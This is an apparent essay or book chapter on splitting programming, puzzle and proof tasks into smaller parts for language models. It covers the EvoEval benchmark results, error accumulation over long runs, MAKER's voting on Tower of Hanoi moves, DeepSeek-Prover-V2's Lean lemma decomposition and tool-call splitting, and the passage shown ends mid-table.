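Separate prompts help only if the model can solve the parts, and a smaller problem isn't always an easier one. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduced EvoEval, a set of benchmarks that GPT-4 created by rewriting HumanEval problems. For one benchmark, GPT-4 split each of 50 problems in half, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Every model had one attempt at each whole problem and each half.

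| Model | Whole problems solved, of 50 | Halves solved, of 100 | Problems with both halves solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 | 87 | 37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39 | 81 | 33 |
| Claude 3 | 39 | 80 | 32 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 33 | 75 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28 | 75 | 27 |
| Gemini | 19 | 70 | 23 |

GPT-4 solved 94% of the whole problems but only 87% of the halves. The models had probably seen many HumanEval problems and solutions in training, but the halves were new. Xia, Deng and Zhang suggest that the models had memorized solutions without learning the ideas behind them. So whether a part is easier depends on its familiarity to the model as well as its size.

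Claude 3 solved 80% of the halves and 78% of the whole problems, but splitting would still have lowered its score. It solved both halves of a problem only 64% of the time, the rate expected from two independent 80% chances. With one attempt and no test for each half, splitting a problem in two raises the score only if the success rate on each half exceeds the square root of the success rate on the whole. For Claude 3, that threshold was 88%.

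Gemini, the weakest model in the table, was the only one to gain from splitting. It failed 31 whole problems but solved both halves of 10 of them, although someone would still have had to join the halves.

EvoEval also tests the reverse, with a set of 1,074 tasks that each feed the output of one HumanEval function into another. One task, for example, adds two numbers and then multiplies the odd digits of the sum. The prompt states both steps in order, so the model doesn't have to plan them. GPT-4 had already solved both functions separately in 1,018 of these tasks, but it solved only 75% of those when it had to write both steps together. GPT-4 Turbo solved 47%. One line of ordinary code that called the model's two existing functions in turn should have solved nearly all of these tasks.

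These models are now old, but newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did worse in *AutoCodeBench* (2025) on problems that required several functions or classes than on the benchmark as a whole. Claude Opus 4's score dropped the least. These problems may be harder for reasons other than having several parts, since nobody tested the parts separately.

### The model's own errors in its context

In a long task, the context also fills up with the model's earlier answers, some of them wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured the effect of this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

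If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, it can complete about

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps before its chance of a perfect record drops to one half. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step but fell below one half within 15 turns. Looking up a number and adding two numbers were both nearly error-free as separate tasks. The difficulty came from doing them together while keeping track of the total.

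Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce plausible continuations, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of a text that already contains many.

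Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. Those turns are enough for keeping a running total, but not for writing a program whose later functions depend on much earlier ones. Asking models to recheck their previous answers didn't reliably help.

Reasoning changed the results far more. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3 was equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of its earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. The software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the model didn't refer back to its old answers. In a separate test, models had to add up as many numbers as possible in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. None of the models that answered without reasoning first got past six. Among those that reasoned, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120.

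Long runs can now succeed, but they can still fail. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a run that carried out the MD5 checksum algorithm in 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. Repeated sampling made the individual arithmetic operations reliable. In contrast, *LEAD* reports that models given the full strategy for a puzzle still fail on long runs, and concludes that they need to split the work to stay stable. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) examined long answers from more than 50 models and found that earlier errors and length had separate effects. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered more than whether the most recent items were right.

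Reasoning models are also less resistant to a wrong attempt at the problem they are working on. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check each before writing their own. On a test of reasoning about code, one wrong solution lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 89% to 81% and Qwen3-32B's from 76% to 55%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tested only on competition math, lost at most about six points and sometimes nothing. Strong open models got these problems right only some of the time, so the drops would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems.

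Labeling the solution as wrong didn't remove the effect. On a puzzle where solutions are easy to compare, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts from a clean prompt were. This matters for any system that retries a failed function with the failed code still in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from round to round when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved steadily as the number of attempts grew.

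## MAKER: one million small steps with a small model

In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, make more than a million puzzle moves in a row without a mistake. The experiment tests whether a model can carry out a known method, not whether it can write code. It is relevant here because it splits the task as finely as possible, with a separate prompt for every move and a vote on every answer.

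The puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. Discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the player must move all the others out of the way, then move them on top of it. Each additional disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution for D discs takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 discs.

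A model that lists all the moves in one answer fails long before that. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests by Apple researchers in which leading models usually succeeded with five or six discs but almost never with many more. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), accuracy collapsed as the list grew even though the prompt contained an exact rule for choosing the next disc, so not knowing the method doesn't seem to be the main reason for failure. The collapse followed the curve expected from small random errors that add up.

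### One call, one move, one vote

Meyerson and colleagues call their system MAKER. It has three parts:

1. Each model call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. Because the model never sees the older moves, mistakes and clutter can't build up in its context.
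2. The model answers the same prompt several times, until one answer has k more votes than any other.
3. The software throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging.

If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disc, the strategy moves that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. Every position then has exactly one correct answer, so the software can count votes by matching identical answers. The software never checks whether a move is legal, but its format check requires the new position to list each of the 20 discs exactly once.

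### What a lead of k votes is worth

Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for a vote. With k = 3, the right answer can win through the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). Swapping every vote makes the wrong answer win, with probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))³ times the second.

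The ratio is the same for every other sequence, because the winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which gives

P(one move is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If errors on different moves are independent, the chance of getting all s moves right is

P(all moves are right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

For a model that is right 99% of the time, the million-move puzzle looks like this:

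| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Wrong moves expected in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,500 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong move 99 times less likely, which is why a single extra vote takes the system from probable failure to near-certain success.

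### How the cost grows

The same arithmetic explains why long tasks stay affordable. If a task becomes 99 times longer, raising k by one restores the old chance of success. For a target chance of success t, the required lead is approximately

k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. An accurate model needs only slightly more than k votes per move, so the total number of calls grows as s ln s, barely faster than the number of moves.

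Asking for several moves per call changes this. An answer with m moves is completely right with probability p^m. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, it competes with an answer that contains one particular mistake, which has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). Together, these two make up a share p^(m−1) of all answers. The rest contain other mistakes, rarely match one another, and don't help to decide the vote. If c is the cost of writing one move, the total cost is approximately

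c · s · k / (p^(m−1) · (2p − 1)),

which grows exponentially with m. At 99% accuracy and a fixed k, putting 10 moves in each call raises the cost by a factor of 1.1, putting in 100 raises it by 2.7, and putting in 1,000 raises it by 23,000.

The growth is slow at first, so the formula rules out very long answers but not moderately short ones. It also omits the cost of sending the rules and strategy with every call. For a model as accurate as gpt-4.1-mini, requesting 10 moves per call would raise the formula's cost estimate by only about 2%, and the instructions would be sent a tenth as often. This might well be cheaper overall if the model stayed equally accurate on each move.

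### Choosing a model

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a randomly chosen move wrong. They then used the formulas to project how much it would cost to have a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

| Model | Single answers that were wrong | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
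| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.4% | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $22,900 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than gpt-4.1-mini, but it needed the same voting lead and cost almost three times as much per output token. Meyerson and colleagues point out that even a flawless model would have to make more than a million calls. If a cheap model needs a lead of only three votes, a better model can save at most two votes out of three, so it isn't worth a much higher price per call.

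Although gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini, it would cost more overall because it was right only 64% of the time and would need about 100 votes per move. Llama 3.2 3B was never right, so voting couldn't help it. Model size didn't predict accuracy. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, made slightly more errors than gpt-oss-20B, with 20 billion. A small model can therefore be enough, but only if it already makes this kind of move reliably.

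### The run and its repeated errors

Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because OpenAI's service was more reliable. With k = 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Without voting, the same model would have made its first mistake after about 450 moves on average, and about 2,300 mistakes in total. The first three votes settled most moves, so the remaining disagreements added very little to the cost.

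At an error rate of 0.22%, the formula gives this run a 99% chance of success, but only if the model's errors on a given move are independent. An early check was encouraging, since two separate runs over the same 10,000 moves had no errors on the same move. But those moves were only 1% of the puzzle, so the check could easily have missed a few especially difficult ones.

The full run contained such moves. If errors had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. When the software accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, both were wrong on many more moves than that. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves where both were wrong.

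Long answers were a sign of confusion. In one, the smallest disc lay on top of disc 2, but the model treated disc 2 as free to move. It found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and reasoned in circles until it reached the 2,048-token limit used at that stage. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but the model gave them repeatedly for a few moves.

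Red-flagging didn't remove every difficult move. Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The third peg held discs 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from bottom to top, and the right move was to put disc 2 on disc 13. In the wrong answers, the model mistook the first disc in the list for the top one and moved disc 13 onto disc 14. It wrote disc 13 at the start of the list in some of these answers and at the end in others. A vote covers the new position as well as the move, so the software counted these as two different answers, which split the wrong votes. The right move still led in additional samples, but by a far smaller margin than an average error rate of 0.22% would suggest.

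### Executing a method and finding one

Meyerson and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't need state-of-the-art reasoning models and that "relatively small non-reasoning models suffice." That is true of making the moves, but the researchers themselves decided that a step is one move, wrote a strategy that leaves one correct answer in every position, and put that strategy in every prompt.

The MAKER researchers distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution (carrying it out). Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the lab's announcement, likewise describes MAKER's purpose as "flawless execution of a known plan." For the Tower of Hanoi, a plan is easy to find. When the researchers gave models no strategy, the models most often suggested the one in MAKER's prompt. In programming, finding the method is often the hard part, as it was in Parsel's grid-coloring problem.

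A model that knows the method doesn't have to carry it out by hand, either. This program prints every move:

```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disc", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

hanoi(20, 0, 1, 2)
```

*LEAD* cites a report that the same models that failed to list the moves could write a program like this. The natural single-model baseline is therefore one request for a few lines of code, which costs a fraction of a cent, compared with $3,500 for MAKER. Meyerson and colleagues' claim that a single-agent system can't solve the problem holds only if the agent isn't allowed to write and run code.

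They reply that they chose the puzzle to study how reliability changes with length, not to find its solution. It suits this purpose because it can be made as long as one likes and the correct answer to every step is known. Another objection is that real tasks usually tolerate a few errors. They reply that some safety-critical systems tolerate none, and that a strict standard exposes rare failures that researchers would otherwise overlook.

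Both replies are reasonable defenses of the puzzle as a test, but the puzzle still isn't evidence that a small model could handle a task for which nobody has supplied the steps. The most natural use for MAKER is a long series of small judgments that ordinary software can't make, such as reading a million documents for the same piece of information, and the experiment included no such judgments.

### When the wrong answer is the likeliest

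Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct move to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. One such move among a million hardly changes the average error rate, but it is enough to ruin the whole run.

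*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) contains a general version of this result. As the number of votes grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which the model is wrong more than half the time, rather than zero. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a similar system, recommends splitting the steps that the model usually gets wrong further or giving them to a stronger model. But someone has to find those steps first, and the votes may not help, because they agree just as strongly when the model is reliably wrong as when it is reliably right.

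This can happen quickly in Checkers Jumping, which has some hard steps. In that puzzle, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to swap places. *LEAD* applied MAKER's voting rule to it, again with one move per call and the strategy in the prompt. The same general approach had handled a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but on Checkers Jumping with o4-mini, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers per side (143 moves) and only 16% of those with 12 per side (168 moves).

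The model usually chose the right move but then wrote down the new board incorrectly, for example by leaving out one checker in a long row of the same color. Positions in the Tower of Hanoi are easier to copy because each disc has its own number. *LEAD*'s version of the system didn't include red-flagging, which probably matters. MAKER's format check rejects any position with a missing disc, and a similar count of the checkers would have rejected many of these wrong boards before they became votes.

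Slightly larger pieces also helped. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of a 15-checker puzzle right 50% of the time when its answer began with that move, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two moves earlier. The LEAD method uses this by having the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one when several answers for a move differ. The predictions for the disputed move then count as votes.

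With this change, o4-mini solved 56% of the 12-checker puzzles and 76% of the 13-checker ones, using four to five times as many tokens as voting alone. The method can still fail if all the first answers contain the same mistake. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on 17-checker puzzles that the researchers had to raise the number of first answers to 70 per move, which used 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

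Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors could defeat their system on other tasks. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. *LEAD* gives some support for using different models, since they struggled with different moves. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. A mixture might do better on mechanical steps, because the legal questions depend on knowledge, and models trained on similar text may share misconceptions.

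### Without a supplied strategy

Meyerson and colleagues also had gpt-4.1-mini do the splitting, on the task of multiplying two large numbers. At each level, the model proposed several ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones and combine their results, then voted on the proposals. It split each part again in the same way, up to five levels deep, and voted on the answers as well. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, more than the model solved alone.

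This is the paper's only evidence that the approach works when the model has to find the split. The test is modest because schoolbooks explain how to break up a multiplication, and a calculator gives the answer at once. On less familiar tasks, the plan itself is a common source of failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand the overall goal but choose steps that are wrong, incomplete or in a bad order, and finds that these mistakes do more damage as tasks get longer. MAKER doesn't face this problem when it is given the strategy.

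There doesn't seem to be a published test of MAKER on programming. Its voting rule would need to change first, because two correct versions of a function rarely have the same text and identical answers would almost never accumulate. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Running the versions and comparing their outputs, as FunCoder does, would be more dependable. A good test would be better still, because it can reject a mistake that every version shares. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between MAKER's voting, which only adds random repetition, and checks that settle an answer by logic.

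Coding systems already use parts of the idea. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a main agent divided the work into small tasks and gave each one to a new agent with a clean context, as MAKER does with its moves. The main agent sent simple, mechanical tasks to cheaper models. The harder programming and debugging went noticeably worse when the researchers reduced reasoning, even though the work was already divided.

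## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: a large model states lemmas and a small one proves them

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check of each step than majority votes or tests, which can accept wrong answers or functions. In the programming language Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and Lean's checker accepts it only if every step follows logically. Once a model has proved a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one), the lemma never needs checking again. In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used Lean to divide proofs between a large general-purpose model and a small model trained to write Lean.

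### Checking a split before solving the parts

This is an unfinished Lean proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n:

```
theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h1 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  have h2 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Each line that begins with `have` states a lemma. The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. The last line calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for integer arithmetic, which derives the theorem from the two lemmas. Lean can therefore confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved either of them. A programmer who splits a Python program into functions can't check the split this early, because the program can't run until the functions exist.

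The lemmas may still be wrong. Suppose the first lemma had a 4 in place of the 2. Lean would accept the outline, since any number divisible by both 4 and 3 is also divisible by 6. But the lemma is false, because n = 2 gives 6, which isn't divisible by 4. Lean would also accept an outline whose only lemma repeated the theorem, which would leave the whole theorem to prove.

### From a plan to a complete proof

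Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, as the decomposer and a prover with 7 billion parameters as the solver. The process has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 works out a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into steps and writes each step as a Lean lemma that ends in `sorry`.
2. Software turns each lemma into a separate theorem. A lemma may assume the ones before it, so `h2` above would become "if 2 divides n³ − n, then 3 divides n³ − n."
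3. The 7B prover searches for a proof of each lemma, and Lean checks its attempts.
4. If the prover succeeds on every lemma, software puts the proofs back into the outline, which gives a complete proof of the original theorem.

General-purpose models like DeepSeek-V3 struggled to write complete Lean proofs, but DeepSeek-V3 was better at mathematical reasoning than the small prover. Using majority voting, a version of DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered eight of 15 problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition. DeepSeek's final 7B prover, trained later, could prove only one of the 15 in Lean, even with the answer supplied and 512 attempts. The small model specialized in writing Lean, and splitting the work let it help with proofs whose main idea came from the larger model.

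### How much the split helped

The main result comes from miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematics problems in Lean, ranging from school exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half are for developing a system and half for testing it. DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B prover together solved 220 of the 244 development problems (90.2%), which Ren and colleagues describe as nearly matching the 91.0% solved by their final 671B prover.

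These two figures don't come from separate runs, however. Ren and colleagues counted the 220 problems as already solved and gave the 671B prover only the other 24, of which it solved two with 8,192 attempts at each problem. The paper doesn't report how many of the 220 it could have solved by itself.

The 90.2% also counts every problem solved over many rounds of training, with no fixed number of attempts. During those rounds, the prover practiced on these same problems and their lemmas. Ren and colleagues give no score for the 7B prover on the same problems without the split. The closest figure is for their final 7B model, which solved 75.0% of the test problems with 8,192 attempts when it wrote proofs without reasoning first. The 15-point difference probably overstates the benefit of splitting, because the test problems were new to that model.

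The training data provide more direct evidence. Ren and colleagues built hundreds of training examples from problems that the 7B prover had failed to prove whole, but for which it had proved every lemma in DeepSeek-V3's plan. Splitting clearly lowered the capability that the prover needed for these problems. The success rate is unknown, because they don't state how many problems they tried or how many attempts the prover had at each whole theorem. They chose a small prover to save computing but don't say how much it saved.

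### What the final models gained from training

DeepSeek next trained models that plan and prove in a single answer. For each hard problem solved by splitting, Ren and colleagues combined DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and the assembled proof into one training example. They fine-tuned a 671B model on these examples and many other proofs that Lean had accepted, then used reinforcement learning to reward each correct proof. At first they also penalized proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan, which they report improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. They then trained a new 7B model on the large model's proofs.

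The lemmas were also useful as training problems. A prover learns nothing from a theorem it never proves, but it may prove one of the theorem's lemmas and learn from that.

The table shows how the final models did on the 244 test problems. No second model wrote plans for them.

| Final model | Reasons before the proof | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts | Tokens per attempt |
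|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 443 |
| 7B | Yes | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% | 4,489 |
| 671B | No | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 762 |
| 671B | Yes | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% | 6,752 |

Planning within a single answer seems to help the 7B model. With reasoning, the model solved more problems in 32 attempts than it did in 1,024 attempts without reasoning, and it used about a third as many tokens. Part of this gain may come from the additional training the reasoning mode received.

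With one attempt per problem, the 7B model is nearly as good as the 671B model. On harder problems, it needed 8,192 attempts to do about as well as the large model did with 32, and used up to 170 times as many tokens. Even if each of the small model's tokens cost 96 times less, in proportion to its size, the large model would be cheaper.

The best earlier 7B model that wrote whole proofs solved 70.8% of the test problems with 1,024 attempts, nine points fewer than DeepSeek's. Some of that improvement probably comes from the split proofs, but DeepSeek also added other problems and had a much larger model to learn from. Ren and colleagues don't report a version trained without the split problems, so it's unclear how much splitting contributed to the final scores.

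Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025) later also used splits as training data in *Spark-Prover-X1*. They had more than four million theorem statements, about half of which their provers couldn't prove. They used a language model to split the unproved statements into lemmas, then added the resulting outlines to the training data for another 7B prover, even though the lemmas had no proofs yet.

### False lemmas and lemmas that are too hard

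A plan can split a problem into lemmas without making it easier. One of DeepSeek's sample outputs is for a 1992 Olympiad problem. The task is to prove that if p, q and r are whole numbers with 1 < p < q < r, and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then they must be 2, 4, 8 or 3, 5, 15. The final model's outline has four lemmas. The first three are the obvious bounds that p is at least 2, q at least 3 and r at least 4, and the fourth is the theorem itself.

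The fourth lemma still contained all the difficult work, which involves limiting a quotient to three possible values and examining each. The outline also ends with another `sorry` in place of the final step, so Lean checks only that the statements are well formed, not that the lemmas imply the theorem.

When a prover fails on a lemma, Lean's error message shows what went wrong in that attempt, but not whether the lemma is false or just hard. Only a proof or a disproof settles that. A single counterexample disproves the claim that 4 always divides n³ − n, but a false lemma in advanced mathematics may be very difficult to disprove. Until someone does, the system may waste thousands of attempts trying to prove it. Proofs of later lemmas that rely on it may also be useless.

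Checking lemmas informally first can avoid some of this waste. In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that before any agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. The agents also had trouble judging difficulty. One estimated that a lemma would take days, but on the fourth day another noticed that its proof depended on Ribet's theorem, a major result that was expected to take months.

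### Rewriting the plan after a failure

*Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta Prover, a ByteDance system that replaces a plan when it can't prove some of the plan's lemmas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first tries to prove the whole theorem. After each failure, the model receives its faulty proof, Lean's error message and, if it misnamed a known theorem, a list of similar ones, then tries to repair the proof.

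If repeated repairs fail, Gemini writes a plan and turns it into a Lean outline. Software extracts the lemmas, and Gemini tries to prove each one with the same cycle of attempts and repairs. If any remain unproved, Gemini receives a list of them and writes a new outline. This repeats until every lemma has a proof or the system reaches its limit on outlines. The list doesn't show which lemmas are false and which are just hard, so Gemini has to guess whether to correct a statement, split it further or take a different approach.

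Delta Prover solved 95.9% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 88.9% for DeepSeek's 671B prover. Of the 20 Olympiad problems in that set, it solved 17 and DeepSeek's prover solved 10. The two systems used different models, so rewriting plans may account for only part of the difference. Gemini also wrote the plans and proved the lemmas itself, so the result doesn't show whether better plans would be enough for a small prover.

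### The large Lean projects of 2026

Recent projects have split far longer proofs, but they used strong systems throughout, so they provide no evidence about weak solvers. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, using a shared graph of theorem statements to decide what to prove next. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful run took about six billion output tokens, which would cost $240,000 at the Fable 5.2 price given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In October, dozens of agents directed by staff at Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, into Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's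 *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The agents belonged to AxiomProver, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, and AxiomProver ranks first on the Lean project's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems. The agents started with a blueprint based on the published proof, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe a flaw in the published argument for one major theorem, which they had to prove another way.

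## Tool calls in a 3D editor: moving exact work from the model to ordinary software

In DeepSeek's system, the models wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. When a language model operates another program, ordinary software can sometimes produce part of the answer for it.

### A tool call as a small piece of code

Models operate other programs through tool calls. An application gives the model a list of tools with a description of each, and the model replies with a line such as

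```
move_file(source="notes.txt", destination="archive/notes.txt")
```

To write a tool call, the model has to choose an operation (`move_file`), a target (`notes.txt`) and any other arguments (here, the new location). The application runs the call and returns the result, and the model then makes another call or stops.

These choices aren't equally hard. *AgentFlux* (Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divided them between Qwen-2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with one model naming the tool and the other writing its arguments. The test had 50 file-management tasks and 12 tools. The score is the share of expected calls that the system made, as judged by GPT-5.

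| Names the tool | Writes the arguments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 28.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 88.5% |

The small model was weakest at choosing the right tool, and correct arguments don't help if it calls the wrong one. A longer list of tools made its choices worse. When Kadekodi and colleagues added 18 tools from two other applications, Qwen's score on the same tasks fell from 16.0% to 10.4%.

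*Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5% when models chose the tool in a separate step and answered in plain language instead of a strict format. Because both changed at once, the separate step may account for only part of the gain.

### α-UMi: three small models instead of one

An early system, α-UMi, gave different parts of the job to different models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, trained one of Meta's LLaMA 2 models on the whole job, made three copies, and trained each copy further for one role. The planner decides what to do next, the caller writes the tool calls, and the summarizer writes the final answer for the user.

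On ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of real web services, α-UMi's three 7B models together completed 70.9% of the tasks, compared with 71.1% for GPT-4. The paper reports 60.7% for ToolLLaMA, an earlier 7B model trained for the same benchmark. But ToolLLaMA's scores in the six task categories average 66.7%, so α-UMi's lead over it was probably about four points, not ten.

The benefit of splitting is clearer when the models' actions are measured against recorded answers. On familiar tools, a single 7B model chose the recorded action 53.3% of the time, compared with 58.9% for α-UMi's three 7B models and 59.7% for a single 13B model. Splitting therefore improved agreement nearly as much as doubling the model's size. It required three times the storage and 1.3 times the training compute, but no more time per task. The gain depended on the shared first stage of training, since copies trained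 only on their own roles chose the recorded action just 45.1% of the time.

A single model may not need the split if its training is narrow enough. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 77.6% pass rate on ToolBench for a single 350-million-parameter model. But its judge assessed the answers without running the tools and gave ToolLLaMA only 30.2%, so this result can't be compared with α-UMi's.

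### One request in the 3D editor

In α-UMi, a model makes every choice. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) describes a 3D editor in which ordinary software makes two of those choices. A scene is a structured list of objects and their parts, which people have labeled in advance. A label such as `#maya` names one object, while one such as `.detail` marks every part of a certain kind. The editor accepts only a fixed set of operations. A user can type a call directly in the form `$S(selector).op(args)`, where the selector picks out the parts to change.

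Suppose a user asks the editor to make Maya's details slightly smaller (an invented request, with an invented operation name):

1. The software looks up the labels that match the request and finds the target, `#maya .detail`.
2. It matches "smaller" to an operation on its list, such as `scale`.
3. The model receives the request with the target and the operation already filled in. It only has to decide what "slightly" means, for example 0.9.
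4. The software checks the finished call, `$S(#maya .detail).scale(0.9)`, and runs it as an edit that the user can undo.

If a request contains several edits, the software first separates them wherever the division is clear. It leaves ambiguous choices to the model, but these were rare. In the tests, the software supplied the target for 31 of 32 operations and the operation itself for 31 of 32.

The model still does one job entirely by itself, suggesting a name for a part that has no label, because the software has nothing to look up.

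### From 27% to 85%

Gowda tested nine models without further training. Five were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder (2024), with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and four were recent Anthropic models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Before the split, each model wrote the whole call from a prompt containing the scene, the valid selectors and the list of operations. The table compares three of the models before and after the split.

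| Task | Items | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 14B | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
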